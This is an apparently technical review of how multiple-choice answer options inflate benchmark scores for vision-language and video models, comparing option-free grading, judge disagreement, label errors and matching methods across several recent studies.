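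*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) reports only a "weak to moderate correlation" between multiple-choice and open-ended results. This needn't conflict with the correlation of 0.91 here, because a correlation depends heavily on which models are compared. Both results suggest that a multiple-choice test can separate strong models from weak ones but still be a poor way to choose between models of similar ability.

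### Replacing the right answer with "none of the above"

Liu and colleagues also made a multiple-choice version in which they removed the correct option, moved the others up, and added "None of the above" at the end as the new correct choice. A model that works out the answer before looking at the options should find that the answer is not among them.

In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to name the environment in a picture of dense trees. It rejected the shopping mall, the street and the home, then rejected "None of the above" because the picture showed a forest, and finally chose "home". On the filtered MMMU questions, accuracy fell from 74.1% to 66.2% for GPT-4.1 and from 80.9% to 72.3% for GPT-5 mini. The losses were larger on the text-only MMLU-Pro, where Llama-3.3-70B fell from 71.0% to 22.9%.

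To find out what went wrong, Liu and colleagues took the questions that a model had answered correctly in the original form but wrongly in the changed one, and used a language model to check whether the written reasoning supported the chosen option. For four downloadable models, the reasoning didn't match the choice in 12% to 22% of replies to the original form and 47% to 64% of replies to the changed form. These percentages come only from questions on which the change caused a failure, so they overstate how often such contradictions occur in the test as a whole.

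The options can also influence how a model describes the image. GPT-4.1 had to name the medium of a painting by Margaret Gere. With egg tempera among the options, it described a matte, chalky surface and correctly chose egg tempera. Without that option, it described the same painting as having rich, layered colours and chose oil paint. Someone reading either explanation alone would probably think that the model had examined the picture before drawing a conclusion. Together, the explanations suggest that it settled on a plausible option first and then found features to match.

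Liu and colleagues also found that models often chose the letter that had belonged to the right answer before the change, which they take as a sign that the models had memorised answer positions. On MMMU this happened in 31% to 43% of cases, apparently counting only wrong replies. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a four-option question has only three wrong options after the change, so a random wrong choice would match the old letter up to a third of the time. On MMLU-Pro, where nine wrong options usually remain, the rates of 29% to 36% are well above the 11% expected by chance.

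Even there, memory isn't the only explanation for choosing the old letter. Suppose the options are 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the right answer is 5, at letter C. Removing the 5 moves 6 up to C. A model that picks the number nearest to 5 then has an even chance of choosing C, because 4 and 6 are equally close.

The models may have known the answers to some of the questions behind the lost accuracy. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* lists "none of the above" among the features that can make an exam question harder than its writer intended, even for well-prepared students. To choose it, a candidate has to be confident enough in an answer to reject every specific alternative, which a user's open question never requires.

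### Training on multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions are also popular for training, because a program can check the answers. They make up 43%, 45% and 80% of the training data for three published reasoning models that Liu and colleagues examined. In the training method they used, the model writes eight replies to each question, and a program rewards those that reach the right answer. Training then makes the replies that scored above the group's average more likely.

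A lucky guess earns the same reward as sound reasoning. When asked for the birth date of a New Zealand actress, the model argued that she was unlikely to have been born on 15 June or 15 July because New Zealand's national holiday falls on 6 February. It eliminated more options in similar ways and chose 5 July 1984, which was correct. Training on that reply would reinforce the faulty argument as well as the correct answer.

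Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 5,000 multiple-choice questions from a dataset called ViRL. Its score on MMMU rose from 51.6% to 56.4% with answer options but fell from 21.4% to 17.1% without them. A developer who checked only the multiple-choice score would have missed that the model had become worse at answering without options. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B also improved with options, from 46.6% to 50.9%, but its score without them barely changed, from 11.8% to 11.6%. The evidence of harm on MMMU therefore comes mainly from the 7B model.

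They then compared training sets, this time using the rewritten benchmarks as the open test. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model follow.

| Training questions | MMMU, with options | MMMU, rewritten | Four benchmarks, with options | Four benchmarks, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 51.9% | 31.9% | 43.7% | 28.5% |
| Multiple choice | 58.3% | 25.3% | 47.8% | 24.7% |
| Multiple choice plus ViRL's own open questions | 58.2% | 33.4% | 47.8% | 29.5% |
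| Multiple choice rewritten by ReVeL | 56.4% | 37.0% | 46.8% | 34.0% |

Training on rewritten questions raised the average open score by 5.5 points over the untrained model and 9.3 points over the model trained on multiple choice. It lowered the multiple-choice score by one point compared with ordinary multiple-choice training. Adding open questions to the multiple-choice ones reversed the drop in open score that multiple-choice training had caused, but the rewritten set still gave a higher open score.

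Part of the advantage may come from practice with the format. ReVeL produced both the training and test questions, so the model had already practiced on true/false lists and comma-separated numbers. The 3-billion-parameter model made its largest gain on EMMA, from 5.7% to 18.6%, and half of EMMA's rewritten questions are true/false lists. But both models also improved on MME-RealWorld, where such lists make up only an eighth of the questions, so format practice probably doesn't explain all of the advantage. Liu and colleagues did not test the trained models on ordinary user requests.

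*FEVO* (2025), which introduces a set of language models for finance, also rewrote its multiple-choice training questions as open ones to stop models from earning rewards by guessing. One multiple-choice question could yield several open ones, each built around a different option.

Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, argue that rewriting throws away something useful. A good distractor represents a common mistake, and a model that falls for it gets a specific correction. They describe the chance of a right answer after faulty reasoning as

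(1 − λ)s + λ/n,

where n is the number of options, λ is the weight of random guessing and s is how strongly the model prefers the right option when it isn't guessing at random. Take λ = 0.5 and s = 0.6. With four options the chance is 42.5%, and increasing the number to ten only brings it down to 35%. Keeping four options but making the wrong ones tempting enough to cut s to 0.2 brings it down to 22.5%.

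Their experiments with text-only models support part of this. They cut each training question to two options, then tested Qwen2-7B on questions with ten. The model scored 39.9% when the remaining distractor in training was the weakest one, 47.0% when it was the strongest, and 46.7% when it was chosen at random. Avoiding weak distractors therefore seems to matter more than finding the strongest ones. Because the test was also multiple-choice, the result doesn't show whether better distractors would have protected the model's free-form answers.

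*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) does the opposite for training. It turns open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions because a program can't verify free-form replies to them and a separate verifier model makes training more complex and expensive.

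## Video questions with the options shown late

Comparing scores with and without options shows how much the options help, but not when they help. A model might use them to decide where to look, or it might look in the same places without them and use them only to choose an answer. Long videos can help distinguish these cases because some systems search a video in steps, choosing at each step which part to inspect next. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, recorded such searches and replayed them, showing the options at different points.

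### Five ways of asking

Their six multiple-choice benchmarks have between 454 and 4,996 questions each. NExT-QA covers everyday actions, LVBench covers hour-long videos, and QBench-Video covers technical quality such as blur and exposure. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered directly, meaning it received frames from the whole video and replied once. The three searching systems were Deep Video Discovery (DVD), Active Video Perception (AVP) and Gaia. DVD works from written captions of the video, while AVP gathers evidence from the footage bit by bit, without captions. Gaia is the researchers' own system, and they don't disclose how it works.

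One LVBench question asks which instruments are on a stage before the actors come on, and offers a harp, a bass, a drum kit and a piano. Piercy and colleagues compared five ways of handling such a question:

- Options from the start: the system knows that it is looking for one of four instruments.
- No options: it has to find the right moment and name what it sees. Two model judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, each rate the reply from 0 to 100 against the text of the correct option. A rating of at least 80 counts as correct.
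- Matching afterwards: a language model reads the free reply and picks the option closest in meaning, without seeing the video. If no option is close, the reply counts as wrong. (In answer matching, by contrast, the marker never sees the wrong options.)
- Options halfway: the researchers return a recorded option-free search to its midpoint, add the options and let the system carry on.
- Options at the last step: the system completes its search without options and then has to choose one.

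### Searching or choosing

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two of the benchmarks. Gemini has no entries in the last two columns because it doesn't search in steps.

| | Options from start | No options (Claude judge) | No options (GPT judge) | Matched afterwards | Options halfway | Options at last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVBench, Gemini | 84.1 | 63.8 | 56.0 | 67.7 | – | – |
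| LVBench, Gaia | 82.3 | 58.7 | 53.3 | 67.8 | 81.1 | 79.2 |
| LVBench, DVD | 73.7 | 50.8 | 46.0 | 58.3 | 75.0 | 70.3 |
| LVBench, AVP | 76.3 | 47.2 | 38.9 | 56.5 | 77.7 | 77.6 |
| NExT-QA, Gemini | 86.7 | 63.2 | 54.0 | 77.1 | – | – |
| NExT-QA, Gaia | 85.5 | 55.5 | 55.2 | 78.4 | 85.1 | 85.5 |
| NExT-QA, DVD | 81.2 | 58.6 | 48.0 | 72.9 | 82.7 | 81.3 |
| NExT-QA, AVP | 83.1 | 49.4 | 37.4 | 72.1 | 82.5 | 82.3 |

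On NExT-QA, Gaia's score fell by 30 points without options, according to the Claude judge. Matching each reply to the closest option recovered 23 of those points, so at least half of the replies that the judge marked wrong were still closer to the right option than to any other. Showing Gaia the options at the last step and letting it choose recovered the other 7, presumably because Gaia could draw on everything it had seen, while the matcher had only the final reply. Showing the options earlier did not raise the score further.

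On LVBench, Gaia lost 23.6 points without options. Matching its free-form answers to the options recovered 9.1 points, and letting it choose from the options at the last step recovered another 11.4. The remaining 3.1 points came from having the options during the search. Across all 18 pairings of a benchmark with a searching system, scores when the options were shown only at the end were within 3.4 points of scores when they were shown from the start. Much of the advantage of multiple choice therefore comes from choosing at the end, and little comes from a better search.

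Replaying a search might itself affect the score, so Piercy and colleagues ran two controls. Resuming a search without revealing any options did not consistently change the score. Fresh searches in which the options first appeared at the last step scored slightly higher than the replayed ones.

Seeing the options changed the systems' behaviour a little. After the options were revealed halfway through, searches for a particular clip rose from 4.0% to 10.1% of next actions, while close inspection of frames fell from 76.2% to 70.2%. The systems didn't stop earlier or move to different parts of the video.

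Piercy and colleagues recommend showing the options late to get a trustworthy score from an existing multiple-choice test. This keeps the options from steering the search, but they still help the model choose its final answer. For someone who asks Gaia an open question about a NExT-QA video, the relevant score is 55.5%, or whatever a fairer grader would give the same replies. The 85.5% from the late-options test predicts that performance no better than the ordinary multiple-choice score does.

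*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) had already compared early and late options in a text-only experiment with 27 language models and 15 benchmarks. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they answered freely. Multiple-choice scores predicted free-answer scores well only when the models finished reasoning before seeing the options. The video systems could still weigh the options against everything they had seen, which may be why their scores stayed high.

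### Correcting LVBench's answers

Piercy and colleagues also had an outside company check LVBench, which *Searching Ultra-Long Videos with Decision Models* (2026) lists among its benchmarks. Its 34 annotators wrote their own answer to each question, noted where in the video the evidence was, and only then looked at the published answer. They dropped 19 of the 1,549 questions as unanswerable and changed the published answer to 313 (20.5%) of the remaining 1,530.

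In 94 cases (6.1% of all questions), the annotators moved the correct answer to another of the original options. In the other 219, the correct answer is now an option whose text they rewrote. These changes don't mean that a fifth of the published answers were wrong. If they had been, even a perfect model could hardly have scored above 80%, and Gemini scored 84.1%. Some of the original questions were plainly faulty, though, including one that has "RACE TO RESCUE" as both its first and last option, with only the last marked correct.

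With the corrected answers, Gemini's score rose from 84.1% to 84.9% and Gaia's rose from 82.2% to 86.3%, which put Gaia ahead. Piercy and colleagues say they don't offer this result as evidence about which system is better. They also have a commercial interest, since Y Combinator's *OnDeck AI* names Dyanatkar as a founder of a company that sells video analysis. They have released the new labels, so others can check them.

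The corrections also make early options look more useful. When Gaia received the options only at the last step, its score fell by 3.1 points with the published answers and by 5.3 with the corrected ones (from 86.3% to 80.9%). Having the options early therefore seems to improve the search somewhat on hour-long videos, but the 5.3-point loss is still a small part of the 24 points that Gaia lost when it had no options at all.

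### Two judges and a pass mark

The size of the drop without options depends heavily on which judge marks the replies. The two judges' average ratings of the same replies differed by up to 14.7 points, for AVP on NExT-QA (68.0 from the Claude judge and 53.3 from the GPT judge). The share of replies rated 80 or more differed by up to 11.9 points. Repeating the marking with the same judge moved scores by less than a point, so the disagreement isn't noise. One judge is consistently stricter than the other on some kinds of reply.

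The two judges also gave the top score to different systems. On Perception Test, another of the six benchmarks, the Claude judge gave Gemini 65.6% and Gaia 64.1%, while the GPT judge gave Gaia 70.9% and Gemini 64.5%. A comparison with human markers would show which judge is more accurate, but Piercy and colleagues don't report one.

The pass mark matters even more. Piercy and colleagues set it at 80 in advance because they had told the judges that 80 means "mostly correct". They then recalculated the results with other pass marks, across all the benchmarks, systems and judges. The last column shows how much of Gaia's format gap disappeared when Gaia received the options at the last step.

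| Pass mark | Average format gap | Largest format gap | Share of Gaia's gap closed at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.0 points | 31.5 points | 33–100% |
| 60 | 15.2 points | 38.2 points | 36–100% |
| 70 | 20.7 points | 49.8 points | 63–100% |
| 80 | 29.1 points | 62.8 points | 79–100% |
| 90 | 42.2 points | 78.8 points | 87–100% |

Given an average chance rate of 24% across the benchmarks, lucky guesses would account for about 9 points of the 13-point multiple-choice advantage at a pass mark of 50, and about 13 points of the 29-point advantage at a pass mark of 80. The claim that showing the options late recovers nearly the whole advantage also depends partly on a strict pass mark, because stricter marking widens that advantage.

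The effect is largest on EgoSchema, where Gemini scored 80.6% with options but only 22.6% or 30.2% without, depending on the judge. Yet both judges gave its replies an average rating of 58, so many of them must have been partly right. Matching each reply to the nearest option gave a score of 73.9%. EgoSchema's questions are broad, and its reference answers are whole sentences. One question asks for the key techniques and steps in working with clay, and the reference answer is only that the person shapes the clay into bricks with a mould. A reply about wetting the mould, packing it and turning out the bricks might be more useful to a user but still be rated below 80. The 50-point drops on EgoSchema therefore mostly reflect how closely a reply follows one particular summary.

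### Changes in the order of systems

On QBench-Video, the system that led with options lost its lead without them.

| | Options from start | No options (Claude judge) | No options (GPT judge) | Matched afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVP | 77.7% | 56.3% | 51.6% | 62.6% |
| Gemini | 74.7% | 64.2% | 60.3% | 66.2% |
| Gaia | 68.3% | 51.6% | 55.2% | 60.8% |
| DVD | 60.9% | 51.0% | 49.0% | 52.1% |

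AVP went from three points ahead of Gemini to about eight points behind, according to both judges. This reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. On the Claude judge's marking, the 95% confidence interval is 18.1 to 24.7 points for AVP's loss and 7.5 to 13.5 points for Gemini's. Gemini also led after matching, which doesn't involve the judges or the pass mark.

On three other benchmarks, NExT-QA, LVBench and Video-MME v2, AVP scored higher than DVD when the systems had options, but DVD scored higher without them, whichever judge graded the replies. On Video-MME v2, AVP led by 14.4 points with options and trailed by 4.2 without them when the Claude judge did the grading. But when the free replies were matched to the options, AVP led again on that benchmark, by 42.1% to 34.1%. Its replies apparently contained enough to identify the right option but not enough for the judges to mark them correct.

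Piercy and colleagues warn against using these results to rank search methods, because the systems run on different underlying models (OpenAI's o3 for DVD and Gemini 2.5 Pro for AVP). That makes it hard to tell why one system does better than another. The difference in models doesn't affect the reversals, since each system stayed the same while the format changed.

Model rankings changed less between formats in a test with more models. For *VideoEval-Pro*, Ma, Ren and colleagues (2025) took 1,289 questions from four multiple-choice benchmarks, more than half of them from LVBench, and gave them to 21 models with and without options. Every model scored between 15.8 and 26.0 points lower without the options. In the paper's results, scores in the two formats have a rank correlation of 0.95, although Ma and colleagues conclude that higher multiple-choice scores don't lead to higher open-ended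 scores. The same six models, from OpenAI and Google, lead in both formats.

As with the MMMU ranking, the agreement is weaker among models of similar strength. Among the eight models that scored between 45% and 54% with options, the rank correlation is only 0.40. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is seventh of these eight with options and first without. It trails InternVL2.5 by 1.6 points with options and leads it by 3.1 without. With 1,289 questions, the standard error of that swing is about 2.6 points if errors are independent, so the reversal could be luck.

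Open marking can also distort a ranking by penalising models that say they can't see the answer. The supplement to *VirtueBench* (2026) reports scores for six small models that received 64 frames per video, or roughly one a minute for an hour-long video. Many of the events in the questions happen between the frames. When no options are shown, a model that points this out gets no credit, while one that makes up an answer is sometimes right.

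On LVBench, these models scored 13% to 17% without options and 38% to 43% with them. Random guessing among four options explains at least three quarters of each model's gain from having options. Qwen2.5-VL-7B came last in both formats. *VirtueBench* attributes this to honest refusals on such tests. Its own test gives credit for refusing when the frames don't contain the answer, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B came second of the six on it with 38.0%. InternVideo2.5-8B, which had beaten Qwen2.5-VL-7B in both LVBench formats, came last with 22.7%.

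### Answering without the video

Piercy and colleagues also withheld the video and left only the question and its options. Gemini kept about half of its full accuracy on average. On LVBench, for example, it scored 40.4% blind and 84.1% with the video. Some of that is guessing, which would earn 25% on LVBench. The share of the score above chance that survives is

(blind accuracy − chance rate) / (full accuracy − chance rate),

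which comes to 26% for LVBench and averages 29% over the six benchmarks. It is lowest on Perception Test, at 12%, and highest on EgoSchema, at 45%.

A model could answer some of the questions without watching the video. An LVBench question asks about the colour of Melania Trump's coat at a meeting in Helsinki, a detail the model could have learned from news reports. An EgoSchema question asks for two materials that someone used to stir paint in a coconut shell, and only one of the five options names two. The researchers also tested five simple rules, such as picking the longest option or the one that shares the most words with the question. The best rule beat chance by 2.9 to 9.7 points, but they picked it separately for each benchmark, after seeing the results.

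Scoring can also distort blind accuracy. QBench-Video's own scoring program accepts only a bare letter, and it gave one of Gemini's blind runs 17.3%, far below the chance rate of 37.3%. Gemini had put the letter in brackets in 562 of the 868 replies. A more lenient program gave the same run 50.8%.

The problem extends well beyond these six benchmarks. In *Video-Index*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks, using up to 300 questions from each. On 35 of them, a method given no video frames scored within five points of Gemini 3.5 Flash with the video, or beat it. For 17 of the 35, the options alone were enough, without the question. The 35 include 19% of the benchmarks released up to 2024 and 34% of those released since. Song and colleagues suggest that language models, which now help write many benchmarks, leave recurring patterns in the questions and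 options.

The figure of 35 may be somewhat high. Gemini 3.5 Flash usually received only 32 frames per video, and its own scores on some of the 35 benchmarks were little better than guessing. With more frames, it gained at least five points on 18 of the 30 long-video benchmarks, so using more frames might have raised some of its scores beyond what a blind method could reach.

Models that are not shown the video score much lower when they are not shown the options either. *Moment-Video* (2026), a test of brief events in videos, has both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Six models that received no video answered only 1.3% to 11.0% of the open-ended questions correctly. They did better on the multiple-choice questions, even though those counted only if the model chose the right answer in every option order tested.

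### Following one character through an episode

Low blind accuracy doesn't guarantee that a multiple-choice question tests the intended skill. In *Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?*, Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and colleagues (2026) asked four models in what order a named character changes outfits in episodes of *The Big Bang Theory*. Each question had five options, including "I don't know". When the options were withheld, the models had to describe the outfits in order. Claude marked each description as wrong, half right or right. A person who re-marked 20 of them agreed with Claude moderately well and disputed none of the full marks.

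| | With options | Without options, counting half marks | Fully correct without options | Open score plus guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 23.3% | 2.9% | 0 of 52 | 22.3% |
| InternVL2-8B | 38.0% | 13.0% | 0 of 47 | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.2% | 19.2% | 0 of 52 | 35.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.2% | 49.0% | 14 of 52 | 59.2% |

The three small models lost 18 to 25 points without options, while Gemini lost 12. Al-Ratrout and colleagues conclude that the gap shrinks as models get better, but guessing alone would produce that pattern, since it helps weak models most. The last column shows the scores given by the guessing formula with five options. For every model except InternVL2-8B, this score is within about two points of the real multiple-choice score.

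Half marks also inflate the open scores. If only full marks count, Gemini falls from 61% to 27%. That 34-point loss is close to those of InternVL2-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B and larger than that of LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, which started at only 23%. The comparison is also rough because the scores with options come from 129 questions and the open ones from about 50. In addition, the small models received just 16 frames per episode, more than a minute apart, while Gemini received the whole video.

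The models differ more clearly in the kinds of errors they make than in how much their scores drop. Invented outfits made up 81% of LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B's errors and 72% of InternVL2-8B's, but only 13% of Gemini's. Another 44% of Gemini's errors were partial matches. A multiple-choice score would count an invented outfit and a nearly correct one as the same mistake.

On these questions, the small models' blind accuracy was between 16% and 26%, close to the chance rate of 20%, so the options alone did little to reveal the answer. To see what the models were using instead, Al-Ratrout and colleagues replaced the character's name with another main character's and kept the video and options the same. The small models changed their answer on only 14% to 31% of the questions. They changed 20% to 43% of answers when the two characters were of different sexes, compared with 7% to 17% when they were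 of the same sex.

A model that followed the named person might sometimes keep its answer after a swap, since the options may not include the new character's outfits. But that can't easily explain why the new character's sex mattered so much. The small models seem to have noticed clothes, and to some extent whether a man or a woman was wearing them, without connecting the clothes to the person in the question.

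## Naming what is in a picture, with and without a list

A question about an hour-long video tests memory, reasoning and wording as well as vision, so a wrong free-form reply can have many causes. Naming the main object in a photograph is simpler, and large collections of photographs already come with the object's name for each image. Testers can use the same photographs and change only whether the model picks the name from a list or gives it without one.

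*Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (2024) reported that models such as GPT-4V and LLaVA named objects much less accurately than CLIP, an older kind of model that matches images with short texts. This was surprising because many vision-language models use CLIP as their image encoder. The paper found that the models contained the information needed to name the object, and attributed their failure to use it in their replies mainly to a shortage of training examples. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the poor performance to wrong labels and to how researchers asked for and scored the answers.

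### Three formats for the same photographs

Kisel and colleagues studied ImageNet, whose standard version sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They had annotators relabel 31,250 images from 625 of those classes, because the original labels allow only one name per photograph and many are wrong. They left out most wild animals, which are hard for non-experts to label. According to the new labels, 38% of the images show objects from several classes, 9.5% don't show the object in the original label, and another 4.3% show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

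The researchers compared three formats:

- Four options: the model picks one of four class names.
- Full list: the prompt contains all 1,000 class names, and the model has to reply with one of them.
- No list: the model names the main object in its own words. A text encoder, which turns phrases into vectors that are close together when the meanings are similar, then finds the class name nearest to the reply.

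The table gives the percentage of answers that match the original labels. "Similar" options are classes that EVA-02, a strong image classifier, tends to confuse with the right one. The four-option scores come from a sample of 625 images, and the others come from all 31,250. Full-list scores on the two sets differ by less than one percentage point.

| | Four options, random | Four options, similar | Full list | Full list, stray replies matched | No list |
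|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6 | 90.7 | 75.4 | 76.4 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 99.3 | 85.8 | 63.9 | 66.7 | 68.7 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 99.6 | 83.7 | 64.1 | 64.3 | 59.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 99.3 | 79.9 | 43.4 | 52.7 | 62.0 |

A fifth model, PaliGemma 2, could not take in the full list and scored 37.1% without it.

InternVL3.5 beats LLaVA-OneVision by 21 points when both have the full list, but trails it by 3 points when neither has it. With over 31,000 images, a 3-point lead is very unlikely to be chance, and LLaVA-OneVision kept its lead with every text encoder Kisel and colleagues tried. LLaVA-OneVision seems to recognise at least as many objects as InternVL3.5 but to perform poorly when the prompt contains 1,000 names. The researchers also numbered the classes and asked for the number instead of the name. On the 625-image sample, LLaVA-OneVision's score fell from 42.6% to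 7.7%, while the other three models lost 4 to 16 points.

### Replies outside the list

Even with the full list in the prompt, models sometimes replied with a name that wasn't on it. InternVL3.5 did this for 0.9% of images, GPT-4o for 5.3%, Qwen3-VL for 10.5% and LLaVA-OneVision for 26.8%. Earlier studies marked all such replies wrong. But if the list has "laptop computer" and the model writes "laptop", the mistake has nothing to do with vision. Depending on the model, between 22% and 36% of the off-list replies were part of a listed name.

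Kisel and colleagues matched each stray reply to the nearest class name, as in the format without a list. This raised LLaVA-OneVision's score by 9.3 points, Qwen3-VL's by 2.9, GPT-4o's by 1.0 and InternVL3.5's by 0.2. They report that 31% to 44% of stray replies matched a correct class, but those figures include images with no valid class, for which their marking under the new labels accepts any answer. Without these images, the share is 40% for LLaVA-OneVision and 21% to 32% for the others, so most stray replies were still wrong after matching.

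Models gave answers outside the list most often on images with no valid class, where LLaVA-OneVision did so 42.5% of the time. Some of these answers must have been good descriptions. ImageNet has no class for seagulls, for example, so a model that recognises one can only name it correctly by ignoring the list.

### Options that are too easy

When the three wrong options are random classes, the four models score within 0.4 points of each other and make almost no mistakes. For a photograph of a keyboard, the wrong options might be "espresso", "bathtub" and "missile", and a rough impression of the image is enough to reject all three.

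The relabelled images show how little recognition multiple choice requires. The annotators judged the original label wrong for 88 of the 625 sampled images. GPT-4o still chose that label for at least 85 of them, presumably because the other three options fitted even worse. The true number of wrong labels is probably below 88, since a second check of disputed images overturned many of the annotators' corrections.

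Similar options lowered GPT-4o's score by 9 points and LLaVA-OneVision's by 19. The paper summarizes the drop as 10–15%, which understates the range. Even with four similar options, GPT-4o looks as good as EVA-02, which scores 90.1% when choosing among all 1,000 classes. When GPT-4o also chooses from the full list, it scores about 15 points lower than EVA-02.

### Matching free replies to class names

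Many earlier studies counted a free reply as correct only if it contained the class name. In *Open-ended VQA benchmarking of Vision-Language models by exploiting Classification datasets*, Ging, Bravo and Brox (2024) cropped ImageNet photographs to the main object and asked questions such as "What's this?" They marked the same replies in several ways to measure how much the marking rule matters.

| | Reply is exactly the class name | Reply contains the class name | Class name is the nearest to the reply |
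|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.0% | 23.2% | 45.1% |
| BLIP-2 OPT | 0.9% | 35.5% | 57.1% |
| InstructBLIP T5 | 19.6% | 20.9% | 41.1% |

LLaVA scores zero under exact matching because it answers in sentences. InstructBLIP, which gives short answers, drops from first to last as the scoring becomes more lenient. Nearest-name matching accepts "a mountain lion" for the class "cougar", which both stricter methods reject. In a separate check on VQAv2, Ging and colleagues found that scores from a GPT-4 judge correlated at 0.97 with human scores, compared with 0.91 for checking whether the reply contains the reference answer and 0.53 for exact matching.

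Kisel and colleagues argue that poor matching is why earlier studies always found models worse without a list than with one. In their own tests, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision did better without the list, even after the researchers matched the stray replies. But the researchers did not re-mark the older models' replies, so some of the change may come from using newer models. They also used the same images to choose the best text encoder for each model, which slightly favours the scores without a list.

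The prompt also helped the models by including instructions that few users write. These were to give the most specific name possible, to avoid words like "dog", and to follow examples such as "golden retriever puppy".

### "A dog" for a golden retriever

Without instructions like these, a model may say "a dog" when the label is "golden retriever". The reply is true and would be enough for many users, but it doesn't match the label. Nearest-name matching doesn't solve this, because it has to assign "a dog" to a single class, and ImageNet has about 120 dog breeds.

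Ging and colleagues' solution was to ask a follow-up question, as a person would. ImageNet's classes belong to a hierarchy in which a Newfoundland is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of animal. If the first reply didn't match the label, a program compared the reply with the broader terms above the label and picked the closest. For "a black dog standing in the water", that term was "dog", so the program asked "What type of dog is this?" If no broader term was close enough, it asked "What type of object is this?" to avoid giving away part of the answer.

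The follow-up raised accuracy by about 11 points on average across eight models, and LLaVA's rose from 45.1% to 57.1%. Part of this gain comes from having a second try rather than from resolving the ambiguity, because models got the follow-up only after failing the first question.

The wording of the first question also affects the reply. Conti, Mancini and colleagues (2025), in *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers*, tested 13 models on ten datasets. Replacing "What type of object is in this image?" with "What type of flower is in this image?", or the equivalent for other subjects, turned an average of 12.5% of generic replies into specific ones. The original question also leaves unclear which object to name. For 30% to 60% of wrong replies, depending on the model tested, a separate image-tagging model found the named object elsewhere in the picture.

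A model judge can be too lenient by accepting any reply that is true. On datasets of car and aircraft models, Conti and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL-7B scored 0.8% when the full label had to appear in the reply, and 63.0% when a small language model judged whether the reply and the label agreed. Most of the replies that the judge accepted must have been far less specific than the label.

In *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort replies by how specific they were, instead of giving a single verdict. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, leaving out the few refusals.

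| | As specific as the label, or more | Slightly too general | Much too general | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, food and pets | 39.5% | 4.3% | 39.4% | 15.4% |
| The same, told to "be specific" | 51.2% | 6.2% | 22.4% | 16.8% |
| The same, after training on birds | 69.0% | 5.1% | 10.7% | 15.2% |
| Cars and aircraft | 4.0% | 12.8% | 74.5% | 8.1% |
| The same, told to "be specific" | 12.8% | 29.3% | 45.6% | 11.0% |
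| The same, after training on birds | 26.2% | 54.2% | 5.1% | 14.5% |

Under strict marking, the untrained model would score 4% on cars and aircraft, though only 8% of its replies were false. Some of the general replies may reflect ignorance, since someone who can't tell one type of aircraft from another would also say "an aircraft". The training experiment helps to distinguish these replies from ones where the model knew a more specific name but didn't give it. Angheben and colleagues trained the model on 3,000 bird photographs and rewarded correct replies that were as specific as its best attempt at the same image. On flowers, food and pets, the share of specific names rose by almost 30 points and the share of errors hardly changed. Bird photographs can't have taught the model the names of flowers, so it must already have known many of them. On cars and aircraft, errors rose by more than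 six points, which suggests that some of the vague replies there came from uncertainty.

Partial credit is another way to handle general answers. Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, place both the reply and the label in a hierarchy and compare the paths that lead to them:

precision = shared steps / steps in the reply's path

recall = shared steps / steps in the label's path

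Suppose the label's path is object, animal, dog, retriever, golden retriever. The reply "dog" has a precision of 3/3 and a recall of 3/5, while "Labrador retriever" has 4/5 for both. The paper combines the two with a harmonic mean, which is 0.75 for "dog" and 0.80 for the wrong breed. Precision alone is therefore the better measure for a user who needs to avoid false information.

Scoring replies by their position in the hierarchy changed the ranking of eight models on photographs of plants and animals. GPT-4 came first under exact matching, but Qwen-VL-Chat scored higher on precision and the combined score because GPT-4's names were more specific and more often wrong. Placing replies in the hierarchy is also error-prone. The best automatic method chose the same position as a person for only 47% of 416 replies, although its other choices were often close.

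### How marking changes the format gap

Kisel and colleagues varied the options, the labels and the text encoder, so their results can show how much the gap between formats depends on each. The next table gives this gap as each model's score with four options minus its score without a list. The last column is based on the text encoder setting that gave the lowest score without a list.

| | Random options, original labels | Similar options, new labels | Similar options, new labels, worst encoder setting |
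|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.7 points | 14.9 points | 21.9 points |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 30.6 points | 14.1 points | 25.1 points |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 40.4 points | 22.4 points | 29.4 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 37.3 points | 19.4 points | 25.5 points |

Harder options and better labels cut the gap roughly in half. A poor encoder setting then adds 6 to 11 points, even though the models' replies are identical. A format gap therefore doesn't directly measure how much multiple choice inflates a score. For GPT-4o, random guessing among four options would explain 5.6 of the 14.9 points in the middle column.

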